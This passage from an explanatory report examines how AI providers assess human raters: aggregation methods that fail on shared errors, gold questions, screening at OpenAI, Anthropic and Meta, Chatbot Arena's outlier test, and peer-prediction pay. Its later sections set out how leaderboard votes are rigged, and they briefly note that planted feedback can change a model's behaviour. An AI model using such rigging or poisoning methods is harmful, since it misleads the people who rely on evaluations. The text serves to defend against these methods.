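The expert is right on all 100 answers, while the four ordinary raters are each right on 80 and make the same mistakes on the other 20. The Dawid-Skene method starts by treating the majority's label as correct, so it scores the four as 100% accurate and the expert as 80%. When it recalculates the labels using these scores, the four still outvote the expert on the 20 disputed answers. The labels therefore stay the same, and the calculation stops with the wrong scores.

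The method fails because it assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as the method's key assumption. If four raters each made independent mistakes on 20% of answers, all four would be wrong together on only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of answers. These four agree with each other and disagree with the expert on 20% of answers, so if their errors were independent, by far the most likely explanation would be that they are right.

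Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in simulations for a master's thesis on medical tests. When some raters tended to make the same mistakes, the method underestimated their error rates and overestimated those of raters who judged independently. Walter and Irwig had given the same warning about their X-ray readers. The second reader appeared less accurate than the other two, but shared mistakes by the first and third could also have produced this result.

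Raters of AI answers do share errors, as programmers did when judging code for Wen and colleagues, and crowdworkers did when judging confidently worded answers for Hosking and colleagues. If a provider had pooled Hosking and colleagues' own verdicts with those of a larger number of crowdworkers, this method could well have scored the researchers as less reliable than the crowdworkers.

With four or more raters, a provider can test whether the votes fit the assumption of independence. But Walter and Irwig note that the test may have little power to detect a problem, and a poor fit can have other causes. In the example with the expert, the false explanation fits the votes perfectly, so no test based on the votes alone could reject it.

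Even correct estimates of raters' accuracy aren't enough if the provider treats shared errors as independent. Suppose four raters who always vote alike are right 80% of the time, and an expert who judges independently is right 95% of the time. The usual formula gives each of the four a weight of 1.39, or 5.55 together, against 2.94 for the expert, so the four always outvote the expert. But their votes contain no more information than one vote. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating such a group as a single voter. The group's weight is then 1.39, so the expert outvotes it, which is better because the expert is right in 83% of their disagreements.

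### What breaks the circle

The most direct remedy for a bias that raters share is for the provider to check some answers itself. It can do this before the rating starts and mix the checked answers into the raters' work as gold questions, or it can check answers that people have already rated.

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, when raters followed the true order only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT put just 11% of pairs in the right order because it started by assuming that every rater was reliable. Accuracy rose to 90% when the researchers used each rater's results on five pairs with known answers to set the starting estimate of that rater's reliability, η.

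A good starting point was enough in the simulation because the simulated raters made their mistakes independently. It wouldn't be enough in the example with the expert. If the provider checks five of the 20 disputed answers, finds that the expert was right about all of them, and fixes those five labels in the calculation, the four ordinary raters each match 95 of the 100 labels and the expert matches 85. The calculation therefore still rates the four as more reliable and keeps their labels for the other 15 disputed answers.

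The provider therefore has to score raters on the checked answers alone, without mixing in a much larger number of estimated labels. To estimate overall accuracy, it should choose which answers to check at random, because the four ordinary raters would score zero on a sample of disputed answers. Checking disputed answers is a more efficient way to find out whom to believe when raters disagree, and whether several of them make the same mistake. But it can't reveal an error that everyone makes, including the expert, so the provider also needs to check some answers on which all raters agree.

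A provider that can't check an answer itself can use experts' judgments to help estimate how reliable its raters are. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to labels from two language models, although the method normally needs more than two raters. The researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting error rates and assumed that the models were more often right than wrong.

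Walter and Irwig point out that treating an expert as infallible introduces error into the estimate of a rater's reliability. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a rater 80%, and they err independently, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of yes-or-no questions, so the rater will look six percentage points less accurate than they are. If the expert and the rater share a bias, the rater may look better than they are. A second expert can help the provider estimate how often the first is wrong, but not if both tend to make the same mistakes. On a question of taste, even several experts can't supply a right answer, and a low score may mean only that a rater has unusual preferences.

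Later outcomes can test both expert and ordinary raters. A provider might learn that a program crashed a month after raters approved it, or that a tenant lost a dispute after following advice the tenant had rated highly. These outcomes arrive late and for only some answers, and a tenant can lose despite good advice. An outcome is useful for judging raters only if whatever misled the rater doesn't also affect the outcome. Return visits don't meet this condition, because flattery can increase them as well as ratings.

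## How do providers screen and monitor their raters?

Providers can test paid annotators before hiring them, hide test questions in their work and dismiss those who do badly. They can't do this with a product's users or a comparison site's visitors, so they mostly filter their ratings afterward. Both approaches are fairly good at catching inattentive raters. They are much worse at catching errors that careful raters share, and they don't help when the pay, the deadline or the question makes good ratings unlikely.

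### Entry tests and training

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes in detail OpenAI's early procedure for choosing and training annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Staff first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then wrote instructions. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the staff had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the staff often enough.

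For InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI added a broader entry test. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

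Annotators who passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without testing, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures are not evidence that the test made ratings more consistent. However, the test was meant partly to find people who notice harmful content and who know different communities, and such people may disagree more. The two groups may also have judged different answers.

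Meta used a four-stage test for the annotators of *Llama 2* (2023). *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, used a simpler one. Candidates had to pick the better answer in at least 9 of 10 easy pairs. Fifty people took the test, and the researchers hired 16. Someone who guesses has a 1% chance of passing such a test, but someone who gets 80% of easy pairs right has a 38% chance. Passing is also weak evidence of skill on harder pairs. In the main task, the annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

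### Checks hidden in the work

Annotators who pass the entry test may later stop paying attention. Gold questions, which have known answers, can catch this. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, mixed one such conversation into crowdworkers' assignments and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

Providers need many gold questions, whose answers they already know, to tell careful raters from careless ones. Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of gold questions right, while another does equally well when paying attention but guesses on 30% of items. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 17, the careful rater fails about 2% of the time, but the other passes almost half the time. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 89, the second rater passes less than 5% of the time. A provider therefore has to spend a noticeable part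 of its budget on gold questions.

Gold questions also need clear answers, so they test attention more than judgment. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers almost always marked down answers to the wrong question, which gold questions typically test for, but missed most of the factual errors in confidently worded answers. Annotators may also learn to recognize gold questions that appear too often.

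To check whether an annotator is consistent, a provider can show them the same pair of answers twice, some days apart and with the order reversed. Someone who always clicks on the left answer will contradict themselves every time, and someone who guesses will do so about half the time. The check won't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because they will choose the same answer both times.

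Providers can also compare annotators with each other by giving them the same items. In OpenAI's summary project, 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool. The Dawid-Skene method also needs this overlap to estimate each person's error rates. Without shared items, a provider can mistake the difficulty of an annotator's items for poor work. For *Llama 2*, three people judged each of about 4,000 prompts, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Agreement was lowest when the two models were about equally good, so an annotator given those comparisons would have looked less reliable than one given easier ones.

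Time checks catch people who couldn't have read the answers. At 250 words a minute, two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read, so a verdict after five seconds is suspicious. But someone can leave the page open and do something else, and slow readers can still be wrong. OpenAI's speed requirement instead excluded people who were too slow, some of whom may have been checking most carefully.

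### Audits by staff, and removal

OpenAI's researchers occasionally did the annotators' task themselves and checked how often their answers matched. When comparing one set of summaries, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. An annotator who disagrees with an auditor on a quarter of such comparisons may therefore be as good as the auditor. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion presumably corrected some mistakes, but it may also have led some researchers to give in to their colleagues.

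OpenAI also checked whether annotators' standards were changing. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written summaries. Because the two sources stayed the same, a change in how often annotators chose one over the other would mean their criteria had shifted. OpenAI found little change beyond noise.

The company dismissed its worst-performing raters. But leaving out ratings from people with poor agreement, or ratings given with low confidence, didn't improve its reward model. These ratings were less useful than the others, but they still contained some information, and removing them left less data to learn from.

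Anthropic screened its raters only lightly for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). About 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of its early data, so the researchers reviewed only those people. They looked at how varied and sophisticated each person's conversations with the model were, assuming that people who write well also judge well. They banned a few whose work was very poor, but didn't filter anyone by the quality of their ratings.

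When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two matched about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. This casts some doubt on the theory but doesn't disprove it, because the researchers had also let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. Reviewing people's writing quickly identifies those who put in no effort, but it doesn't show whether they check facts. Anthropic noticed that its crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

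### Meta's experiment with three annotators

Using several annotators per item costs several times as much as using one, so a provider needs to know when the extra judgments are worth the money. Nie and colleagues tested this for Meta's chatbot characters. Three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the results. The first version kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed; the second kept all three verdicts on every pair, including contradictory ones; and the third kept one randomly chosen verdict per pair.

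The researchers then tested how often each model predicted the annotators' choice on new pairs. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy against one randomly picked verdict, and the second is accuracy on pairs where the annotators all agreed.

| Training data | Model that scores each answer separately | Model that reads both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 59.0%, 66.8% | 59.1%, 67.1% |
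| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0%, 70.9% | 60.6%, 72.9% |
| All three verdicts | 58.9%, 70.6% | 61.5%, 72.1% |
| One random verdict | 60.2%, 71.0% | 60.7%, 72.5% |

Single verdicts hid most of the improvement from training. On pairs where the raters were unanimous, the models that score answers separately improved by about four percentage points, whichever version they were trained on. Those that read both answers together improved by five to six points.

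A simple formula explains most of the gap between the two tests. If a reward model picks the better answer with probability a, the annotator does so with probability r, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

When a rises, agreement rises only 2r − 1 times as much, where r is the share of pairs on which annotators pick the better answer. If r is 65%, this factor is 0.3, so a real improvement of four points raises agreement by only 1.2 points. A provider would need roughly ten times as many test pairs to detect it.

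Random rating errors do less damage in training. If one annotator picks the worse reply by accident, another annotator's accident on a similar pair may offset the error, and the model mostly learns what the verdicts have in common. Models trained on one verdict per pair did as well as models trained only on unanimous pairs.

The practical lesson is to pay several annotators to rate each test item but only one to rate each training item. OpenAI had done something similar in 2020. It usually collected one rating per comparison because additional comparisons helped more than better ratings. A majority of three annotators agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. But to choose between reward models, OpenAI used only high-confidence ratings, with a cutoff set for each annotator so that these ratings were expected to match the researchers' choices about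 80% of the time.

Nie and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to factual questions, where they suspect training data needs stricter agreement. They asked annotators which reply was more engaging, and people can reasonably disagree about that. If annotators all overlook the same false claim, they will be unanimous, and the error will end up in the test set as well.

For its image-generation training data, Meta required several reviewers to agree that a picture was appropriate at that point in the conversation and that the description given to the image generator fit the earlier messages.

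Meta's 2026 report explains what annotators saw on the screen, which questions they answered and when they rewrote a bad reply. But its account of annotation describes no entry test, no pass mark for continuing and no rule for removing anyone, and the report gives no agreement rate for the three-annotator experiment. OpenAI's papers from 2020 and 2022 gave more detail on these points.

### Trust scores for users

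Gold questions don't suit a product's users, because they haven't agreed to take tests and most give too few ratings. A provider or comparison site can instead require an account, use a puzzle to block automated voting, or limit how many votes an account may cast in a day. The puzzle doesn't stop bored people from voting carelessly, and capable AI agents may get past it. A daily limit prevents one careless visitor from casting 500 votes, but it doesn't make any vote more accurate. It also restricts enthusiasts, and people can get around it by opening more accounts.

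A trust score estimates how reliable a person's latest rating is, based on their other ratings. Ju and colleagues tested several versions at Meta in 2022. Each user wrote about ten short messages and labeled each one safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. In most experiments, half of the users were "helpers", who labeled correctly, and half were "trolls" of some kind.

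To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and had it predict the labels in that part. A label was suspicious if it contradicted the prediction. They could then remove the suspicious labels, remove every label by users with too many suspicious ones, or do both.

One method combined the two kinds of evidence in a formula:

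score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

where trust is the probability that the model gives to the user's label. Suppose a label has a trust of 0.6, α is 0.5, and the researchers remove anything below 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the label stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.4 and it goes.

The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. Lazy trolls labeled 80% of their messages at random. "Gaslight trolls" wrote only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognize as unsafe, and labeled them all safe.

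| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Remove every wrong label (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that looking at a user's whole record helps. The table supports this only in part, because removing whole users worked less well than removing single labels. Even an ordinary troll labeled one message in five correctly, and removing the troll took those labels away from the classifier too. Combining the two methods worked best because it removed the worst users entirely and checked the labels of everyone else.

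None of the filters helped against the gaslight trolls, and most made the classifier worse. The training data contained no correctly labeled examples of subtle unsafe messages, so the model had nothing to compare the false labels with. Filtering also did slight harm when everyone was honest, because it removed some correct labels.

The researchers also tried the method on conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages people had sent to the bot to be of poor quality, for example because they were rude or made no sense. Looking at a user's other messages helped identify the poor ones. But this test didn't cover dishonest ratings, and someone who is rude to a chatbot may rate its answers fairly.

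Trust scores also require a record for each user, and a person who has rated two answers in a year hardly has one.

### How Chatbot Arena looks for unusual voters

Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, removed conversations that mentioned a model or its developer by name, since the voter may have known which model was answering. They also flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe, using an automatic tool from OpenAI.

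In addition, they proposed a test for visitors whose votes don't fit the votes of others:

1. When a visitor votes on a pair of models, look up all past votes on the same pair. Record a vote for the second model as 1 and a vote for the first as 0.
2. Calculate p, which is roughly the share of past votes that were at least as high as this one. The exact formula adds 1 to both the number of such votes and the total.
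3. After j votes, calculate M = −2 × (the sum of the natural logarithms of the visitor's p values). Small values of p make M large.
4. Compare M with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large M would get by chance. Do this at five randomly chosen moments in the visitor's first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks.

For example, suppose that 9 of 99 past voters preferred model B to model A. A new vote for B has a p of (1 + 9) / 100, or 0.10, and adds 4.6 to M. A vote for A has a p of 1 and adds nothing. If the site accepts a 10% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary visitor, spread over the five checks, the threshold after ten votes is about 35. A visitor who chose B eight times out of ten would have an M of 36.8 and be flagged, but seven votes for B would not be enough.

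The test is weak at catching people who click at random. After 100 votes on pairs like this one, a random clicker would have chosen B about 50 times and reached an M of about 230, below the threshold of 243. A check at that point would catch fewer than a third of random clickers. The published formula also never treats a vote for the first model in a pair as suspicious, because it gives every such vote a p of 1, however rare those votes are.

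Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 visitors they had hand-picked for repetitive or meaningless questions, such as "hi" typed 100 times, and on 25 who seemed normal. It flagged 13 of the abnormal visitors and one of the normal ones. They report this as a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged visitors who were abnormal. The true positive rate was only about half, mainly because the abnormal visitors the test missed behaved normally some of the time.

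The share of correct flags would be much lower on a real site. If 200 of 10,000 visitors were abnormal and the same rates held, the test would flag 104 of them along with 392 normal visitors. About four out of five flags would be mistaken, and some of the people wrongly flagged would be honest visitors with unusual tastes. The false alarm rate is very uncertain because the trial had only 25 normal visitors, but even at 1%, almost half of the flags would be wrong.

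### Annotators who use a chatbot

Annotators can now paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Most of the usual checks would miss this, and some would reward it. A good chatbot gets clear-cut gold questions right and gives fairly consistent verdicts on repeated questions. To pass a check on response time, an annotator can wait two minutes before submitting.

Annotators would probably agree more often if they consulted chatbots. When Banerjee and colleagues compared helpfulness judgments, two AI judges agreed with each other more often than two humans did. If three annotators on a project all consult the same chatbot, their ratings will seem to confirm one another, and a method that weights people by agreement will count their ratings more heavily than those of colleagues who read the answers themselves.

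When a rater uses a model to make the judgment, the provider pays a human wage for something it could have bought from a model for a cent or two. It also gets the model's biases in data labeled as human preference. These might include a bias toward answers in the model's own style, which the provider may have hired people to avoid.

Written explanations are harder to produce without reading the answers, though a chatbot can write them. OpenAI's summary project had annotators write their interpretation of each summary before they saw the original post, and staff sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. A live conversation about a particular comparison is a better check than a written explanation, but a company with thousands of annotators can hold very few such conversations.

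### Tiredness and distress

A rater's judgment may also change during a long day, or after many conversations about abuse and suicide. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that such changes could bias training data, and they propose an audit. They don't measure the effect on any rater.

They are mainly concerned with distress rather than ordinary tiredness, and suspect that people under lasting strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of ratings come from people in this state, and it makes them more likely to choose such an answer by δ, the overall chance of that choice rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings won't remove this shift, and neither will checking whether raters agree if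 they work under the same conditions.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If annotators work in groups of n and ratings within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent opinions is the number of annotators divided by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48 independent opinions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration and say nobody has directly measured the correlation for this kind of work.

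Their one prediction about raters themselves is that a rater's preference for unconditional support grows with the time spent on distressing material. Only companies with individual rating histories can test this. Their planned pilot study would compare the emotional style of three versions of a public model to check whether their measures of style work. It would not test whether the raters' state caused any difference. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and it may not apply to raters who compare AI-written recipes and cover letters.

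A provider could measure fatigue with its own data by assigning comparisons in random order, spreading gold questions over each session and comparing each annotator's early answers with their late ones. Random order prevents a difficult batch at the end of the day from being mistaken for fatigue. Comparing annotators with themselves matters because those who work ten hours may differ from those who stop after two.

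### Pay, time and instructions

Removing individual raters doesn't help if the job gives everyone a reason to produce unreliable ratings. Suppose a comparison pays 50 cents. An annotator who takes two minutes earns $15 an hour, and one who skips the fact-checking and takes one minute earns $30. A provider can dismiss those who hurry, but their replacements will have the same incentive.

Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. Some of them pointed out that one type of model took longer to reply, which reduced their hourly earnings, so Anthropic raised the rate. Its researchers learned of the problem because they kept in touch with the workers by chat and email. A check of individual quality might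 only have shown that people were starting to rush.

Time limits have a similar effect. In a study by Wen and colleagues, readers had three minutes for a passage that took about fifteen minutes to read. Hiring better readers might have helped somewhat, but they still wouldn't have had time to read it all.

Careful raters can disagree because the question they are asked is unclear. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers comparing two answers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, and they also agreed with the researchers more often. If one answer explains a risky procedure and the other is a refusal, two raters can choose differently only because they weigh safety differently, so a provider would gain nothing by dismissing either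 of them.

Asking raters for more detail doesn't always help. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate answers to clinical questions, found that distinguishing "agree" from "partially agree" made ratings more variable without adding useful information. OpenAI dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because annotators had to guess how someone might use the answer, and replaced it with more concrete questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

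Instructions can also change what the same people prefer. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when it was collecting training data for InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could therefore choose different answers to the same prompt in the two stages.

Providers can also change which answers they show. Before training on comparisons between generated replies, Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs by criteria such as a large difference in length or number of emoji. An annotator who favors long answers then has less opportunity to act on that preference. This works even if every annotator shares the preference, which comparing annotators with one another would not reveal.

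## How far can careless or dishonest ratings distort a result?

Random votes make two models look closer than they are, but they rarely change which one ranks higher. Votes that all favor the same side distort the result much more and can reverse the order.

Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but 10% of the votes come from people who click at random. A then wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% of the votes. If the same 10% all go to B instead, A wins only 0.9 × 60% = 54%.

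More generally, if a share r of the votes is random, A's lead over 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − r, so A stays ahead on average as long as some votes are honest. If a share r is instead cast entirely against A, and A wins a share w of the honest votes, A's overall share is (1 − r) × w. A then loses its lead once r exceeds 1 − 0.5 / w.

| A's honest win rate | With 10% random votes | With 10% against A | Share of votes against A that erases its lead |
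|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.9% | 45.9% | 2% |
| 55% | 54.5% | 49.5% | 9% |
| 60% | 59% | 54% | 17% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 33% |

Random votes shrink a model's lead, and a smaller lead takes more votes to detect. If 10% of votes are random, 10,000 votes are about as informative as 8,100 careful ones (0.9² = 0.81).

Careless or dishonest ratings do more harm when a provider wants to know how common a rare problem is. Suppose 2% of answers are dangerous, and careful raters flag exactly those. If 10% of raters instead flag half of their answers at random, the share of flagged answers rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. The problem then looks more than three times as common as it is, and about 72% of the flags are false.

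Careless votes can also consistently favor one model. A hurried visitor who always picks the left-hand answer is harmless if the site assigns the sides at random, but one who always picks the longer answer will mostly vote for the wordier model. If 10% of voters do this and B's answers are always longer, A wins 54% of the votes, the same share as if those voters had organized a campaign against it.

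### Close rankings and rarely shown models

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, found that removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed which model came first on Chatbot Arena. The study also ran the same test on other rankings, including one of basketball teams.

| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
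|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Basketball results don't depend on raters, yet removing 17 games out of more than 100,000 changes the top team. A fragile first place is therefore mainly a sign that the top two are nearly tied, not that the votes are bad. On Chatbot Arena, the two leaders were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart, so picking the wrong one made little difference. The researchers attribute the stability of MT-Bench's ranking to its expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider.

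In both decisive votes, GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets matter more because the Bradley-Terry formula adjusts a score in proportion to how surprising each result is. If the formula gives a strong model a 90% chance of winning, a win raises its score by 0.1 units and a loss lowers it by 0.9, so one careless vote against it offsets nine wins.

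Careless or dishonest ratings can also distort a model's result more when it has few votes. Suppose a new model has won 550 of its first 1,000 votes and then receives 100 votes against it. Its win rate falls from 55% to 50%. The same 100 votes would lower the win rate of a model that has won 27,500 of 50,000 votes only to 54.9%. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

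### Random votes in Arena's data

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) ranked 64 models using a public set of 55,000 Arena votes and treated that ranking as correct. They then replaced 10% of the votes with random ones and tracked three models. Llama-2-13b rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed at 21st.

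The two models that moved had started three places apart and went in opposite directions, which suggests that chance moved them. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so they averaged fewer than 2,000 each, and a few dozen altered votes could move a model past several others with similar scores. Arena had collected about 2 million votes by then. With 36 times as many votes per model, altering 10% of them would produce only about a sixth as much random variation, so the five-place moves probably overstate the effect on the full leaderboard.

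When the altered votes instead all favored the model being tested, all three models rose in the ranking. With 10% of votes altered, they moved from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th. More data wouldn't reduce this effect if the share of one-sided votes stayed the same.

Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes is careless. Zhao and colleagues found no study of how its typical visitor behaves, and the share can't be estimated from disagreement among voters, because careful people disagree too. The researchers gave four computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

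A site could estimate the share of voters who click at random by occasionally pairing a normal answer with an obviously broken one. Random clickers would choose the broken answer half the time, so if 4% of voters chose it, about 8% would be clicking at random. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers failed a similar check less than 3% of the time, which implies that at most about 6% of those judgments were random. But they were paid, and visitors to a free site have less reason to read both answers.

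### Deliberate manipulation

Some people have a reason to vote dishonestly, because a high rank is good publicity for a developer and gamblers can bet on the leaderboard. DeFi Rate describes contracts on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket that depend on Arena's text ranking on December 31, 2026. If two companies tie in rank, Polymarket compares their scores, using unrounded values if necessary, so a tiny difference could decide a bet.

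Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena without bot protection or other defenses. That figure counts only votes on contests involving the model the manipulator wants to move. Because the site picks the models, a manipulator who votes only on those contests would have to go through more than 10,000 contests in total to move a model by one place, according to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. But in their offline simulation, a more efficient strategy improved rankings with only hundreds of votes.

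When Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with Arena's developers, the site already had protection against bots, a test for malicious users and limits on how fast anyone could vote. The collaboration led the site to begin adding logins and reCAPTCHA, which tries to distinguish people from programs. The researchers concluded that their measures make manipulation substantially more expensive, but did not claim that they prevent it. In September 2025 the site also began removing votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

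Filtering can leave much of the distortion in place. Min and colleagues tested a rule that discards a vote if it contradicts the models' past results too strongly. With the loosest setting, the two most effective strategies raised a model ranked 92nd by nine or ten places. With the strictest setting, which discarded any win by a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, they still raised it by six or seven.

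A strict rule of this kind also distorts results even when no one cheats. If model A beats model B 75% of the time, the rule throws out every vote for B, and A appears to win all their contests.

These studies document no case of dishonest votes changing Arena's public ranking. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes accepted on the live site. They voted only for ties to avoid affecting the results, so the test doesn't show whether later checks would have removed harmful votes. An anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated the ranking to win bets, but Arena's team disputed the claim, and no public evidence confirms it. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because successful manipulation would look like ordinary voting, and outsiders can't see who cast which vote.

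Someone who plants enough feedback in a training set could change how a model behaves, not just its ranking, so providers need to protect training data too.

### Limits, delays and review

The simplest protection is to limit how much one account can influence the result. Suppose 1,000 visitors cast five votes each and prefer model A 55% of the time, while one other account casts 1,000 votes for model B. A's share falls to 2,750 of 6,000 votes, or 46%, so B wins. If the site counts at most 20 votes per account, A gets 2,750 of 5,020, or 54.8%.

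Arena could apply such a limit by giving less weight to very active accounts when it calculates the ranking. People could still cast as many votes as they like, as Arena's FAQ says they can.

A provider that waits before using an account's ratings has time to learn about the account. After a month, it may have enough ratings to notice a pattern and can leave out all of them, including the earliest. Waiting is hard to combine with rapid training. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours, which leaves little time to review the feedback. However, Cursor's feedback is harder to fake, because a programmer who keeps bad code to mislead the model has to work with that code.

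Providers can also review the ratings that matter most instead of a random sample. Huang, Shen and colleagues published a method for finding them:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much the gap between two closely ranked models would change if each vote were missing.
3. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

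The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. It can miss fragile rankings because the second step is an approximation, but the last step confirms any change it finds. A person can then read the decisive votes. If two votes decide first place, the provider should probably report a tie, whether or not the voters were honest.

A gentler approach may be enough for careless raters. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for a short reason with each vote, which might lead people without an opinion to think again or skip the question. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking how confident the voter is. Both requests would probably reduce the number of votes, and a dishonest voter can claim to be certain.

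### Can a provider pay for honesty?

Paying raters to agree with one another can leave honest raters earning less. Suppose Ana dislikes an answer, and when one rater dislikes an answer, the next still likes it 60% of the time. If Ana is paid for matching the next rater, she can expect to earn more by approving the answer, because that gives her a 60% chance of a match instead of 40%.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The provider treats Ana's rating as a forecast of the next rater's. Her approval counts as forecasting a 90% chance that the next rater will approve, and her rejection counts as forecasting a 60% chance. She earns $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. For example, if she rejects and the next rater approves, the error is 0.4 and she earns $0.84. If the next rater also rejects, the error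 is 0.6 and she earns $0.64.

| Ana's real opinion | Expected pay if she approves | Expected pay if she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the answer | $0.91 | $0.82 |
| She dislikes the answer | $0.67 | $0.76 |

Ana now earns more by being honest in both cases, if she expects the next rater to be honest. The provider needs to know the 90% and 60% figures, but not whether the answer is good.

The main objection is that raters may all settle on the same uninformative rating. If everyone approves every answer without reading it, each rater earns $0.99 per answer, while honest raters average about $0.89 and have to read the answers.

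*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses this by rewarding two raters for how often they agree on the same answer, minus how often their ratings would match on different answers. Raters who approve everything earn nothing, because their ratings match 100% of the time in both cases. In the example, honest raters agree on 83% of shared answers and would match on 76% of different ones, so they earn 7 points. But if half the answers are long and raters approve exactly those, their ratings match on 100% of shared answers and 50% of different ones. They earn 50 points for judging length, compared with 7 for judging quality.

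The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), doesn't require the provider to know the percentages in advance. Each rater answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The main part of the score is

log(share who gave this answer / share that raters predicted would give it)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

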